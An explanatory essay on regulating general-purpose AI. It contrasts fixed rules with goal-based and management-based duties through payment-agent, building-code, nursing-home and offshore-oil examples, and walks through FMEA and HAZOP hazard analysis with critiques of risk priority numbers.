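# Structured hazard questioning and fixed rules in the governance of general-purpose AI

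## What fixed rules, goal-based duties and hazard questions are

Safety regulation obliges companies to keep their products and operations from harming people. Regulators can specify the precautions a company must take, or they can require the company to work out how its own system could cause harm and show that it has the danger under control. Chemical plants and offshore oil platforms have operated under both kinds of law for decades. Legislators now face the same choice over general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people use in ways the developer never listed.

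Suppose an AI agent (a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf) can pay bills from a customer's bank account. One possible law would require human approval for every payment above £500. Another would require the company behind the agent to work out how the agent could make wrongful payments and prevent them. An inspector can check the approval rule against the payment log in an afternoon, but an agent that complies could still send a fraudster £499 twenty times. The broader duty covers those twenty payments, but it protects the customer only if somebody at the company thought of them. An inspector will also struggle to judge whether the company's analysis was thorough enough.

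British payment law has recently moved from a fixed rule towards a goal-based duty. Under the old rule, a shopper could tap a card without further proof of identity for up to £100 at a time, and for a run of taps up to £300 in total or five in a row (Linklaters, *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*). Since March 2026, banks and payment firms with strong fraud controls have been free to choose their own limits, according to *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance. The firm must instead identify that the transaction poses a low level of risk (Lewis Silkin, *FCA consults on removing contactless payment limit*, 2025). The FCA expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future.

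The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) describes AI agents that can initiate, approve and execute payments by themselves. Ministers concede that the current regulations predate AI, and ask whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need to change.

### Four kinds of legal command

A fixed rule, which lawyers usually call a prescriptive rule, specifies the exact action, design or limit required of a company. A goal-based duty specifies the result and lets the company choose the means. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a cliff, where a fixed rule would require a one-metre rail at the edge and a goal-based duty would require that people "shall be prevented from falling over the edge".

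Fixed rules and goal-based duties also differ in when someone decides what the law requires. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, uses the example of driving. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, the regulator decides in advance, and the police need only a speed camera to enforce it. They don't have to judge whether 70 was safe in fog. With a duty not to drive faster than is prudent in all the circumstances, the driver decides while driving, and a police officer has to judge afterwards whether the driver was right.

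Two other types of regulation are not clearly fixed rules or goal-based duties. A performance standard sets a measurable output, such as the time in which everyone must be able to leave a building. Management-based regulation requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan controls and keep them under review, but does not prescribe the precautions or the result. Decker distinguishes it from goal-based regulation because it focuses on process rather than outcomes.

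The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, classified all of these in a 2018 study of high-hazard industries. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* makes two distinctions. A command may require either a means (a particular action) or an end (a result to achieve or avoid). It may also apply at the micro level, to a single contributor to the harm, or at the macro level, to the ultimate problem. American car regulation uses both levels. To reduce deaths in crashes, the regulator issues hundreds of separate standards for features such as lighting, braking and stability, each aimed at one contributor. To improve fuel economy, it sets an average for each manufacturer's whole fleet without prescribing weight, engines or aerodynamics.

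The payment agent supplies an example for each cell:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | A person approves every payment above £500. | The agent rejects at least 99.9% of forged invoices in a set test. |
| **Macro** | The company analyses how the agent could cause a wrongful payment, plans controls and reviews them every year. | The company keeps customers' accounts free of wrongful payments, and pays if it fails. |

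The top left cell holds the classic fixed rule, such as an instruction to install a particular type of valve. The top right holds the performance standard, which fixes a figure but leaves the method open, such as a requirement to show that a building can empty in a designated time. The bottom left holds management-based regulation, such as an instruction to "engage in threat and risk analysis". The bottom right holds general duties and liability, the purest form of goal-based duty, such as a duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards. All four examples are the National Academies' own.

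Everyday labels don't match these distinctions well. The National Academies list "performance-based regulation" in two cells. They also place "goal-based" and "safety case" regulation among the macro-means, although "goal" sounds like an end, probably because regimes with those names in practice require an analysis and a written argument as well as a result. (A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.) It therefore helps to check what a law requires a company to do, whatever its supporters call it.

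Management-based regulation is less flexible than its reputation suggests. The National Academies adapted their scheme from earlier work by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who describes the actions this kind of regulation commands as "aimed to induce managers to focus on the ultimate problem". A company may choose its own valves, but it must do the required analysis even if it has a better idea for preventing accidents. In that sense, as the National Academies point out, the regulation is as prescriptive as any other.

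Real laws mix these types. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices in Article 5, including some forms of social scoring, while Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum interpret the bans as a fixed barrier and the risk-management requirement as management-based. Requirements also vary in precision. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place requirements for the most capable AI models on a spectrum from "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to an order to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They argue that the right level of precision can differ between requirements and change over time.

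### Losses and hazards

Anyone with a duty to analyse risk needs to know what to look for. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a method of working out when each command in a system would be unsafe, distinguishes losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death, a polluted river or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough.

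Engineers at a nuclear power station, for example, can control the release of radioactive material, but not the wind or the distance to the closest city, which partly determine whether a release kills anyone. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss.

For the payment agent, the loss is the customer's missing money. The hazard might be that the agent has issued a payment order that the customer did not authorise. Such an order does not always lead to a loss. The UK government notes that British law now lets payment firms hold certain payments for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a bank that does so may save the money. But a company that relies on the bank to catch the order is relying on something it does not control.

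Hazards are also distinct from their causes. A forged invoice, a misread digit and a malicious instruction hidden in an email could each cause the same unauthorised order. Leveson and Thomas count "brake failure" as a cause, and treat listing it as a hazard as a beginner's mistake, because an analyst who starts from known causes tends to miss the others. They also exclude states that the system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly. Similarly, access to a bank account is not a hazard for an agent that needs it to do its job. A hazard need not involve any failure, since a crew can fly a fully working aircraft into a hillside.

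In everyday usage and much of the law, "hazard" instead means the source of harm, such as a solvent, an unguarded saw or a loose cable. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which the National Academies quote, obliges employers to remove "recognized hazards that are causing or likely to cause death", and an employer would take that to mean dangerous things in the workshop. A powerful AI model might itself be a hazard in this sense, but in the engineering sense it is a component, and the hazard is a state that the whole system, including people, can get into. The engineering sense applies from here on, except in quotations from statutes.

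### A method of finding hazards is not a kind of law

Structured hazard questioning means asking a set list of questions about every part, step or command of a system, such as "What if the agent pays the same invoice twice?" or "What if the approval arrives after the payment has gone?" It is a method for discovering hazards, and a company can use it even if no law requires it. A fixed rule is a form of legal requirement, so the two are not direct alternatives. A fixed rule can require hazard questioning, and the answers can inform new fixed rules.

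A law can use a fixed rule to make hazard questioning compulsory. The clearest example is the American regulation on accident prevention at chemical facilities, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*. It says the owner or operator "shall use one or more" methods from a list. The list includes the what-if review, the checklist, the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA, which asks how each part can fail and with what effect) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP, which applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each step of a process). The company must then update and revalidate the analysis. A parallel standard from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also sets the order of work. The employer must compile written information about the process before the analysis begins, and must consult employees on how to conduct it. An inspector can check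 whether a company has done all of this, but no regulation can fix what the team will find when it asks the questions.

Questioning also produces fixed rules. Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so that "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement to keep the minimum separation. A company that asked thorough hazard questions about its payment agent might decide to require human approval above £500. This is the same rule as in the imaginary statute, but the company would know which danger the rule was meant to prevent and could change the figure promptly if the danger changed. Coglianese and Crum also expect companies under management-based regulation to install their own firm barriers. Much of the dispute is therefore about who writes the detailed rules and how closely those people work with the system.

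### Open-ended deployment

An AI deployment is open-ended when nobody has fixed its users, tasks and connected tools beforehand. A braking system, by contrast, has one job, and Coglianese and Crum see no difficulty in requiring an AI-assisted brake to pass the ordinary test for brakes. They expect performance tests to work much less well for general-purpose models, whose uses vary too widely for any one test to represent. An oil platform is far more complicated than a brake, but it stays in one place, and its operator can know which wells and pipes it has and who works on it. The operator also normally makes any changes to the equipment.

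The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what customers will use it for or connect it to. A customer may use the model to draft letters one week and connect it to a bank account the next, through software from a third company. An analyst's first difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control, but here the model's developer, the firm that built the agent, the supplier of the payment tool and the user all share control. It may not be obvious which of them should be the duty holder, the company legally responsible for controlling the risk.

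Openness, though, is a property of the deployment, not the model. A bank could let the same model pay only five approved suppliers, and that system's boundary could be described on one page. Openness also comes in degrees, and even cars and platforms are partly open, because drivers misuse cars and operators modify platforms.

Coglianese and Crum conclude that AI's uses are too varied for fixed rules to be the main way of regulating it. They argue that regulation works by generalising, so it presupposes a fairly stable class of things whose problems have reasonably well-understood causes. They point to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository that lists more than 1,000 risks associated with AI. This is a good argument against trying to write every precaution in advance. But it is also a problem for structured hazard questioning, because a company cannot ask what might go wrong with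 uses of its model that it cannot foresee.

### Three tests of "outperforms"

The claim that hazard questioning outperforms fixed rules can mean that it finds more hazards, that it leads to less harm, or that it creates duties a regulator can better check and enforce. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Discovery is the easiest to study, because two teams can analyse the same design and compare their lists. Leveson and Thomas recommend their own method on this measure because, in all the comparisons they mention, it found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. Those comparisons cover only forms of questioning. They reasonably leave out fixed rules, because the search for hazards took place before the rule was written, perhaps years earlier and for a different design. A longer list is also of little use if the additions are trivial or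 nobody acts on them.

The most important test of rules-based and goals-based regulation is how well each prevents harm, but there is little evidence on this. Decker found little empirical work that systematically compared the two. This is partly because disasters are rare. Card fraud happens every day, so a bank that changes its limits can see the effect within months, but an industry may go many years without a disaster whether its regulation is good or bad. The National Academies accept that a regulation's effect on catastrophic risk can be hard to establish.

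Fixed rules start with an advantage in enforcement. Under management-based regulation, as Decker describes it, the regulator assesses whether a company's plans are adequate and whether the company follows them, but does not assess the outcomes. Inspectors must therefore be able to tell a thorough analysis from one that is merely long. The National Academies warn that agencies may lack such inspectors, and that smaller companies may lack the staff to do the analysis. They also report that regulators tend to combine management requirements with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. Fraud levels can also aid enforcement in contactless payment. According to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments* (2026), a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a firm is processing payments outside the low-risk exemption. The regulator has dropped the £100 limit but can still monitor the level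 of fraud, which is possible only because stolen money is easy to count.

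## When fixed rules work and when they fail

A fixed rule is easy to check, which helps both the company and the inspector. A payment firm that must get human approval for payments above £500 knows before launch whether its agent complies. It can pay for approval software without worrying that the regulator will later call it inadequate. Under a duty to prevent wrongful payments, the same firm might have to hire a consultant just to find out what the regulator expects.

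This affects small firms most. British workplace safety law relies mainly on broad duties. The 2011 Löfstedt review of that law, summarised by Decker, gave estimates that small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large ones. Some businesses produced or bought long documents covering every conceivable risk, sometimes at the expense of controlling the serious ones. Some small firms have asked for a return to more prescriptive rules.

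Numerical rules are also hard to dispute. One advantage of rules, according to Sunstein (1995) in *Problems with Rules*, is that people who disagree about much else can still agree on what the law is. Two officials may differ over how much risk a bank's customers should run, but they will agree that £600 is more than £500. A numerical rule also gives an inspector less room to favour a company she likes, or to decide after an accident that precautions which looked sensible at the time were unreasonable.

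In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way, and it went back to a numerical limit about three years later. According to a study by King and Sunstein that Decker reports, local people drove much as before, but tourists drove faster and sometimes recklessly. Drivers and police officers argued at the roadside about what "prudent" meant, and contested cases piled up in the courts. The change harmed enforcement more clearly than it harmed safety, at least among residents.

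Fixed rules may matter more where one accident could do more harm than the company could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell, whose argument Decker also sets out, gives the example of contaminated food. The harm could easily exceed the owner's assets, so the threat of a later penalty deters too little and the regulator has to step in beforehand. This is a good argument for acting before an accident, but a compulsory risk analysis does that too.

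Regulators can also write the lesson of a disaster into a rule, so that other companies can learn it without repeating the disaster. Before the financial crisis, American mortgage lenders worked mainly under broad principles that lending should be "safe and sound" and underwriting "prudent". In 2008 the Federal Reserve prohibited lenders from making mortgages without regard to whether the borrower could repay. A lender that opens today has to follow that kind of rule even if nobody on its staff remembers the crisis.

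### What happened when New Zealand dropped its building codes

Measured successes of detailed rules are harder to find than arguments for them. Most of the cases Decker collected concern places that adopted goals instead, because those experiments attracted the most attention. The most striking engineering evidence for detailed rules therefore comes from a country that abandoned them.

Until 1991, New Zealand regulated building safety with a complex set of prescriptive codes. A new law then set broad objectives, such as protecting people from injury, and let either local authorities or private certifiers approve the work. From about the mid-1990s, owners began to find that their homes leaked. Moisture weakened decks, joints and railings, and in the worst cases put part or all of the building at risk of collapse. Decker cites estimates of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of $11.3 billion,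 or about $269,000 a home.

Builders had used the new freedom to adopt cheap methods that nobody had properly tested. Private certifiers and local authorities should have stopped them, but had reasons not to. The certifiers' checks were weak, and some local authorities avoided strict enforcement because they wanted to attract developers.

This doesn't prove that the old codes worked well. They had so many provisions that inspectors chose which ones to enforce, and a 1986 review found that they imposed high costs. Tastes also changed at the same time as the law, and more buyers wanted apartments and plastered "Mediterranean style" houses. Peter May, the political scientist whose account Decker follows, concludes that the leaks would have happened anyway, but that under a more prescriptive regime someone would have been more likely to catch the problem before it became a crisis. That advantage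 is plausible and large, since the cost came from thousands of builders repeating the same mistake.

### The conditions that good rules need

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when a rule is worth writing. It compares rules with standards, which are laws such as "drive prudently" whose content is decided only after the event. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards usually take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires before acting, and a court has to work it out again afterwards.

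Suppose a regulator would spend £2 million writing a rule but only £200,000 writing a standard, and that each use costs everyone involved a combined £100 under the rule and £1,000 under the standard. The rule costs £1.8 million more at the start but saves £900 per use, so it becomes cheaper after 2,000 uses. A speed limit reaches that number on its first morning, but a rule for an unusual chemical process that two factories operate may never reach it.

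Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. That favours rules, but only those that people can look up and understand. He also treats a law's complexity separately from its timing. A rule can be a single number or a 400-page manual, but the manual loses much of the advantage of being easy to look up and understand.

Decker points out that this calculation depends on the assumption that a regulator drafting in advance and an official judging afterwards would settle on the same requirement, so that only the costs differ. That is reasonable for a familiar danger, but with a new one the regulator may require the wrong thing, and no saving per use makes up for that.

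The regulator therefore needs to know what causes the harm. An official who understands why pressure vessels burst can require a relief valve of a certain size. The companies also need to be similar, or a valve that suits one plant will be useless in another. Coglianese and Lazer, whom Decker cites, add that the technology has to stay stable, so that the plants are still similar and the rule still suits them some years later.

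The hardest condition to meet is that the regulator must know enough to choose the right requirement. As Decker accepts, companies almost always know more about their own operations than officials do, so applying this condition strictly would exclude nearly every rule. He suggests a more practical test, based on whether the information available beforehand lets the regulator cover a reasonable share of the expected risks and how much it would cost to learn more.

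A regulator can have good reasons for a rule without knowing more than the best companies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, generally prefers to set goals. But it prescribes specific measures when it needs to bring bad performers up to an acceptable level, or when fair competition requires every firm to take the same precaution. Even an imperfect rule may be much better than the worst firms' own judgement.

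A technology can fail the conditions as a whole and still contain particular problems that meet them. Coglianese and Crum, who oppose fixed rules as the main way of regulating AI, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to harm himself. A regulation might require the chatbot to reply with details of a crisis hotline. The danger and a sensible response are both well known, even if the chatbot's other uses are hard to predict.

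### Banning race and leaving the postcode

First, a rule can fail because it misses something its author did not foresee. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a law meant to prevent discrimination by forbidding AI developers to use any racial variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from other variables that correlate with race, such as American zip codes.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's staff used to approve 70% of white applicants and 40% of equally creditworthy Black applicants. All the applicants live in two postcodes of equal size. The first is 90% white and 10% Black, and the second is the reverse. The lender removes race from its records and trains a model to predict past approvals from postcodes alone. Staff had approved 67% of applicants in the first postcode and 43% in the second, and the model reproduces those rates. White applicants now have an average approval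 rate of about 65% and Black applicants about 45%. The lender has obeyed the law, but a gap of 19 points remains, down from 30.

If the ban covers every use of racial data, it could also make the remaining gap harder to find, because nobody can calculate the 65 and the 45 without knowing which applicants are Black. Coglianese and Crum warn that such a rule can backfire by preventing developers from discovering that their models discriminate. They infer this from how models learn and do not measure it. In a real lender's data, the remaining gap might be much smaller, or larger if the model combined postcodes with other clues.

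I would be a mistake to conclude that no fixed rule could work here.

The ban on using race fails because it controls one input, when the harm lies in the decisions. A legislator could instead cap the difference in approval rates between groups. An inspector could check that cap with the same arithmetic, and it would catch discrimination through postcodes, surnames or anything else. The legislator would have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow, and people disagree strongly about both. But the legislator would not have to list every variable that might stand in for race.

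### Pictures on nursing home walls

Companies can also follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose. The criminologist John Braithwaite compared nursing homes in the United States, where most states had over a thousand rules for them, with those in Australia, which had moved to 31 broad standards. One administrator told him, "Give us the rules, and we'll play the game." In Illinois, inspectors counted the pictures on the walls, presumably to judge whether a home was homelike, and staff commonly tore pictures out of magazines and taped them above the beds before an inspection. Elsewhere, staff had to record how many residents attended activities, so they wheeled sleeping residents into the room and marked them as attending.

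Decker reports that Braithwaite judged the Australian approach more effective. But fixed rules are especially hard to apply to nursing homes, because nobody can define "homelike" by counting. An inspector can tell much more easily whether a relief valve works than whether a nursing home is homelike.

Fixed rules can fail in engineering too. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons", and that staff training put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. Yet nuclear power is also a standard example of an industry too dangerous to run without fixed rules. Operators may need firm limits and also need to understand the reactor when something happens that the limits don't cover.

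Broad goals do not end creative compliance either. Decker cites research on accountants suggesting that people under precise rules get creative about whether the facts fall under the rule, while people under broad goals get creative about what the goal means.

### Rules that fall behind

Rules go out of date because technology changes faster than officials can redraft them. Sunstein, quoted by Decker, wrote that in the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency needed more than a year and a half to prepare a rule internally, another half a year for public comments, and sixteen more months to analyse the comments and issue the rule. At that pace, which is at least 40 months in total, an agency that started on an AI rule in August 2023 would publish it in December 2026 at the earliest.

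Sunstein observed that such delays also encourage agencies to avoid making rules at all. When agencies do make rules, they tend to add new ones to close loopholes and leave the old ones in place. One American nursing home inspector told Braithwaite that they used only about 10% of the rules repeatedly and that most went unused. As rules accumulate, they become much less predictable, because a company cannot know which ones its inspector will apply.

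### The Norwegian comparison

Norway regulates its offshore oil and gas industry mainly through functional requirements, which are close to goal-based duties. Politicians had long supported this approach, but in 2019 the Auditor General criticised the work of the Petroleum Safety Authority, the industry's regulator, and prominent politicians began to call for more prescriptive rules. Langøy and Braut try to explain this change in *An Attribute Perspective on Regulatory Regimes in Risk Governance*.

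The analysis uses an engineering method for choosing between designs. It scores each type of regime from 0 to 4 on six attributes, then weights the attributes by how much each of two groups seems to care about them. One group, "the Regulated", combines companies, unions and civil servants, and the other is elected politicians.

| Attribute | What it concerns | Functional | Prescriptive | Weight: Regulated | Weight: politicians |
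|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Whether the regulator commands or persuades | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sanction | How severe the penalties are | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Intervention | How far the legal norms interfere | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Competence | How much expertise the regulator's staff need | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Transparency | How much the public can see | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
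| Knowledge-based | How far the regime uses industry's standards and expertise | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For the Regulated, the weighted marks add up to 3.00 for the functional regime and 1.85 for the prescriptive one. For politicians, the prescriptive regime scores higher, at 3.10 against 2.00. The two groups disagree because politicians put most weight on penalties and visible control, while the Regulated care more about expertise.

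The marks are Langøy and Braut's own judgements. They estimated the Auditor General's weights from how often certain words appeared in the audit report, then gave politicians the same weights. The result is also fragile. The functional regime gets a 4 for competence because it demands so much expertise from the regulator, which an agency short of experts would see as a drawback. Swapping the two competence marks gives prescription the higher score under the Regulated's weights, 2.75 to 2.10.

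None of the six attributes measures accidents, which Langøy and Braut say are too rare to judge the regimes by directly. But they remark that the auditors never explained why safety seems to have improved for decades under a system that punishes so little. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks safety requires prescriptive rules, but nobody can say how much of the improvement the regime produced, because there is no record of Norway under prescriptive rules over the same decades.

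### Rules that can change

A rule has to stay the same while an inspector applies it, but it can be revised later, so fixed rules need not be as rigid as critics often claim. Sunstein recommends letting officials and citizens soften rules through legitimate revision. He also favours rules that allocate entitlements without specifying outcomes. Emissions trading comes close to this, because the government fixes the total amount of pollution and companies trade permits to decide who cuts how much.

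Governments often revise rules only after a disaster, as Britain did with its offshore safety rules after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. A legislature can force an earlier review by giving a rule an expiry date. For example, the £500 threshold for the payment agent could lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it based on new fraud figures.

A rule can also respond to measured performance. The law might set the threshold at £500 when fewer than one payment in a thousand turns out to be wrongful, and at £100 otherwise. An inspector could still check compliance from the payment log. Coglianese and Crum suggest something similar for AI developers' risk-management duties. If a training set or model design has already leaked sensitive information, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or official approval of the company's plans.

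The HSE's Approved Codes of Practice, of which there were 53 in 2011, are another solution. A company may depart from a code, but if it is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant part, the court can find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. This lets a small firm follow the code without worrying about whether it complies, and lets a firm with a better idea use that idea and explain why. Schuett and colleagues would start AI regulation with principles and move towards more specific rules over time.

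Each exception makes it harder to predict how a rule will apply, and a company with good lawyers will look for the exception that suits it. Performance triggers depend on honest reporting and on events that happen often enough to count. Explosions are too rare, so the regulator would have to use an earlier sign of trouble, such as the number of relief valves that fail a routine test.

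## How FMEA and HAZOP question each part of a system

A regulator can't require a test for relief valves until someone notices that a relief valve can stick. Engineers have long used FMEA and HAZOP to find such problems. FMEA starts from a system's parts, while HAZOP starts from what should be happening at each point in the system.

### Listing the ways each part can fail

FMEA dates back to a 1949 US military standard, according to Barsalou (2022) in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) applied it to the hardware of the Apollo Moon programme, to find the items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

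*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a car system that helps drivers avoid hitting the vehicle in front. A radar and a camera detect an object ahead, and a controller estimates the probability of a collision and warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes by itself.

The analyst first divides the system into parts and writes down each part's function. The collision probability estimator, for instance, calculates how likely a crash is. The analyst then lists the ways each function could go wrong, which engineers call failure modes.

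The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which military contractors used until the 1990s, lists the minimum set of failure conditions to consider. An item might operate too early, fail to operate on time, operate intermittently, fail to stop on time, lose its output or produce a weakened output. For example, a car's brakes could come on when the road is clear, not come on at all, come on in bursts, stay on after the danger has passed, cut out halfway or press too weakly. The analyst must also add any failures specific to the system.

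Next, the analyst traces each failure mode back to its possible causes and forward to its effects on the part, the level above and the whole system. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next. For example, a faulty radar sends the wrong distance, so the estimator calculates the wrong probability and the car doesn't brake.

The team enters all this in a worksheet and scores each failure. Sulaman and colleagues' worksheet has 21 rows, including these three:

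| Part and function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | S | O | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability estimator: calculates the probability of a collision | The estimate is wrong | Software defect in the calculation | Risk of hitting the vehicle in front | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| Brake controller: activates the brakes | Control of the brakes fails | Software defect or communication failure | The automatic brake doesn't work properly | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
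| Brake system: switches from automatic to manual braking | The manual brake doesn't activate | Software defect in handling events or queues | Improper braking and a possible crash | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

### The risk priority number

The three scores are for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), each from 1 to 5. The team multiplies them to get the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = S × O × D

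On five-point scales the RPN runs from 1 to 125. Car manufacturers usually use ten-point scales, which raise the maximum to 1,000. The manual brake gets 5 for severity because its failure could cause a crash. It gets 4 for occurrence because the software is complex, and Sulaman and colleagues put the likelihood of a failure at 10%. The brake also gets 4 for detection because existing tests and reviews have a 20–39% chance of catching the defect. Its RPN is therefore 5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

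A high detection score must mean the failure is hard to detect. Otherwise good tests would raise the RPN and make a failure look more dangerous. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the scale "difficulty of detection", which is a clearer name. If the team scored ease of detection by mistake, the estimator's 5 would become a 1 and its RPN would fall from 80 to 16. The brake controller's 2 would become a 4 and its RPN would rise from 24 to 48. The team would then give priority to the failure its tests were more likely to catch.

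This mistake is easy to make. Sulaman and colleagues define the scale backwards when they describe the method, and so does Barsalou in one passage, though both use it correctly in their examples.

In the last step, the team acts on the results and then scores the failure again. For the collision estimator, the actions listed in the worksheet are functional tests and a code review. Severity is the hardest score to reduce and usually requires a different design, because better prevention and testing make a failure rarer or easier to catch but no less harmful. Barsalou describes a university that used FMEA to plan student housing and gave high renovation costs a severity of 7. The university switched to interior rooms whose layouts were easy to change, which cut the severity to 3 and the RPN from 560 to 210.

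A team can also complete the worksheet without improving the design. The Department of Defense said in 1980 that the most common criticism of the method was probably its limited use in improving designs. It blamed analysts who worked too late or in isolation from the designers. A law that requires an FMEA could easily produce the same result.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Suppose one failure rarely happens but disables a car's brakes, and another often makes a dashboard light flicker. A team might score the brake failure 5 × 2 × 2 and the flickering light 2 × 5 × 2. Both get an RPN of 20, although the brake failure could kill someone and the light almost certainly won't. Nine combinations of scores give that same RPN.

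The scores are only ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. On Sulaman and colleagues' occurrence scale, a score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%, which is 5,000 times as high.

The severity scale has a similar problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes how the FMEA scale combines annoyances, the loss of secondary functions, the loss of primary functions and threats to safety in a single ranking from 1 to 10. There is no reason to think that the step from an annoyance to a breakdown equals the step from a breakdown to a death. The paper also raises the question of whether a hazard is less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection doesn't change the severity, but it does affect the risk, because a defect that testers catch before a car goes on sale can't hurt anyone on the road. Detection would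 make more sense as a probability than as a rank.

Even the size of a change in the RPN is hard to interpret. On five-point scales, only 30 of the numbers from 1 to 125 can occur. Lowering one score by one point can reduce the RPN from 125 to 100, or from 2 to 1. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* lists such gaps and duplicate values among its reasons for calling the method "seriously flawed".

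The lowest RPN in the collision-avoidance worksheet, 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, belongs to an attacker who impersonates a sensor. A failed warning display gets 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Sulaman and colleagues call the attacker's low RPN misleading, since the attack could make the whole system unsafe. Replacing the ranks with real probabilities would not fix this. It would push the attack even further down the list, because the team had put its probability at 0.01%. That estimate is the real weakness, because an attacker chooses when to act, which makes a component's failure rate a poor guide to how often attacks will happen.

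People still use RPNs despite these faults. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, uses them even though it states that the number is "not reliably suited for prioritization".

The car industry has known about the problem for years. AIAG (2008), the American industry's standards group, suggested in its FMEA manual that companies not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. Under the older practice, according to Quality Digest (2020), any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. The 1980 military procedure also put severity first, telling contractors to begin with failures that could cause death, severe injury or major damage.

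In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table covers all 1,000 combinations and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*). If the rating is High, the team must improve the controls or record why the existing ones are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other. A Low rating requires nothing.

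Doubling the scores in the earlier example makes them fit the ten-point scales. The brake failure then scores 10, 4 and 4, which is High in the table. The flickering light scores 4, 10 and 4, which is Medium.

Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 randomly generated combinations of scores. The table rated 3,199 of them High, and 249 of those had an RPN below 100, so a company that used 100 as its cutoff, as some do, would have missed them. Real worksheets don't contain random scores, so the proportion in practice could be quite different.

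Action priority still depends heavily on the team's estimate of occurrence. A failure with a severity of 10 gets a Low rating whenever the team scores its occurrence as 1, even if no test could detect it. The attacker who impersonates a sensor could end up at the bottom of the list again, although the old rule about severities of 9 and 10 would have caught it.

### Asking how a process could depart from its design

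Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the early 1960s, according to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023). In a chemical plant, the danger often comes from the material inside the pipes, which may be too hot, under too much pressure or flowing the wrong way. HAZOP therefore examines the process as well as the equipment.

Teikari (2014) describes the procedure in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*. Before the meetings, someone divides the plant into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe. The sections should be small enough for the team not to miss anything, but large enough to keep the work manageable. For each section, the team needs a statement of the design intent, or what should happen there. It then combines guide words with measurable properties of the process, such as flow, pressure, temperature and level.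 For example, "reverse" and "flow" give "reverse flow", a deviation from the design intent.

The team discusses each deviation in turn and records its consequences. If a deviation could lead to an accident, the team also looks for every possible cause, identifies the existing safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. If not, it recommends a change.

For example, imagine a pipe that carries cooling water from a pump to a jacket around a chemical reactor. The reaction inside gives off heat. The design intent is that 20 litres of water a second flow from the pump to the jacket whenever the reactor is running. Part of the team's record might look like this:

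| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump loses power | The reactor overheats and may burst | High-temperature alarm and standby pump |
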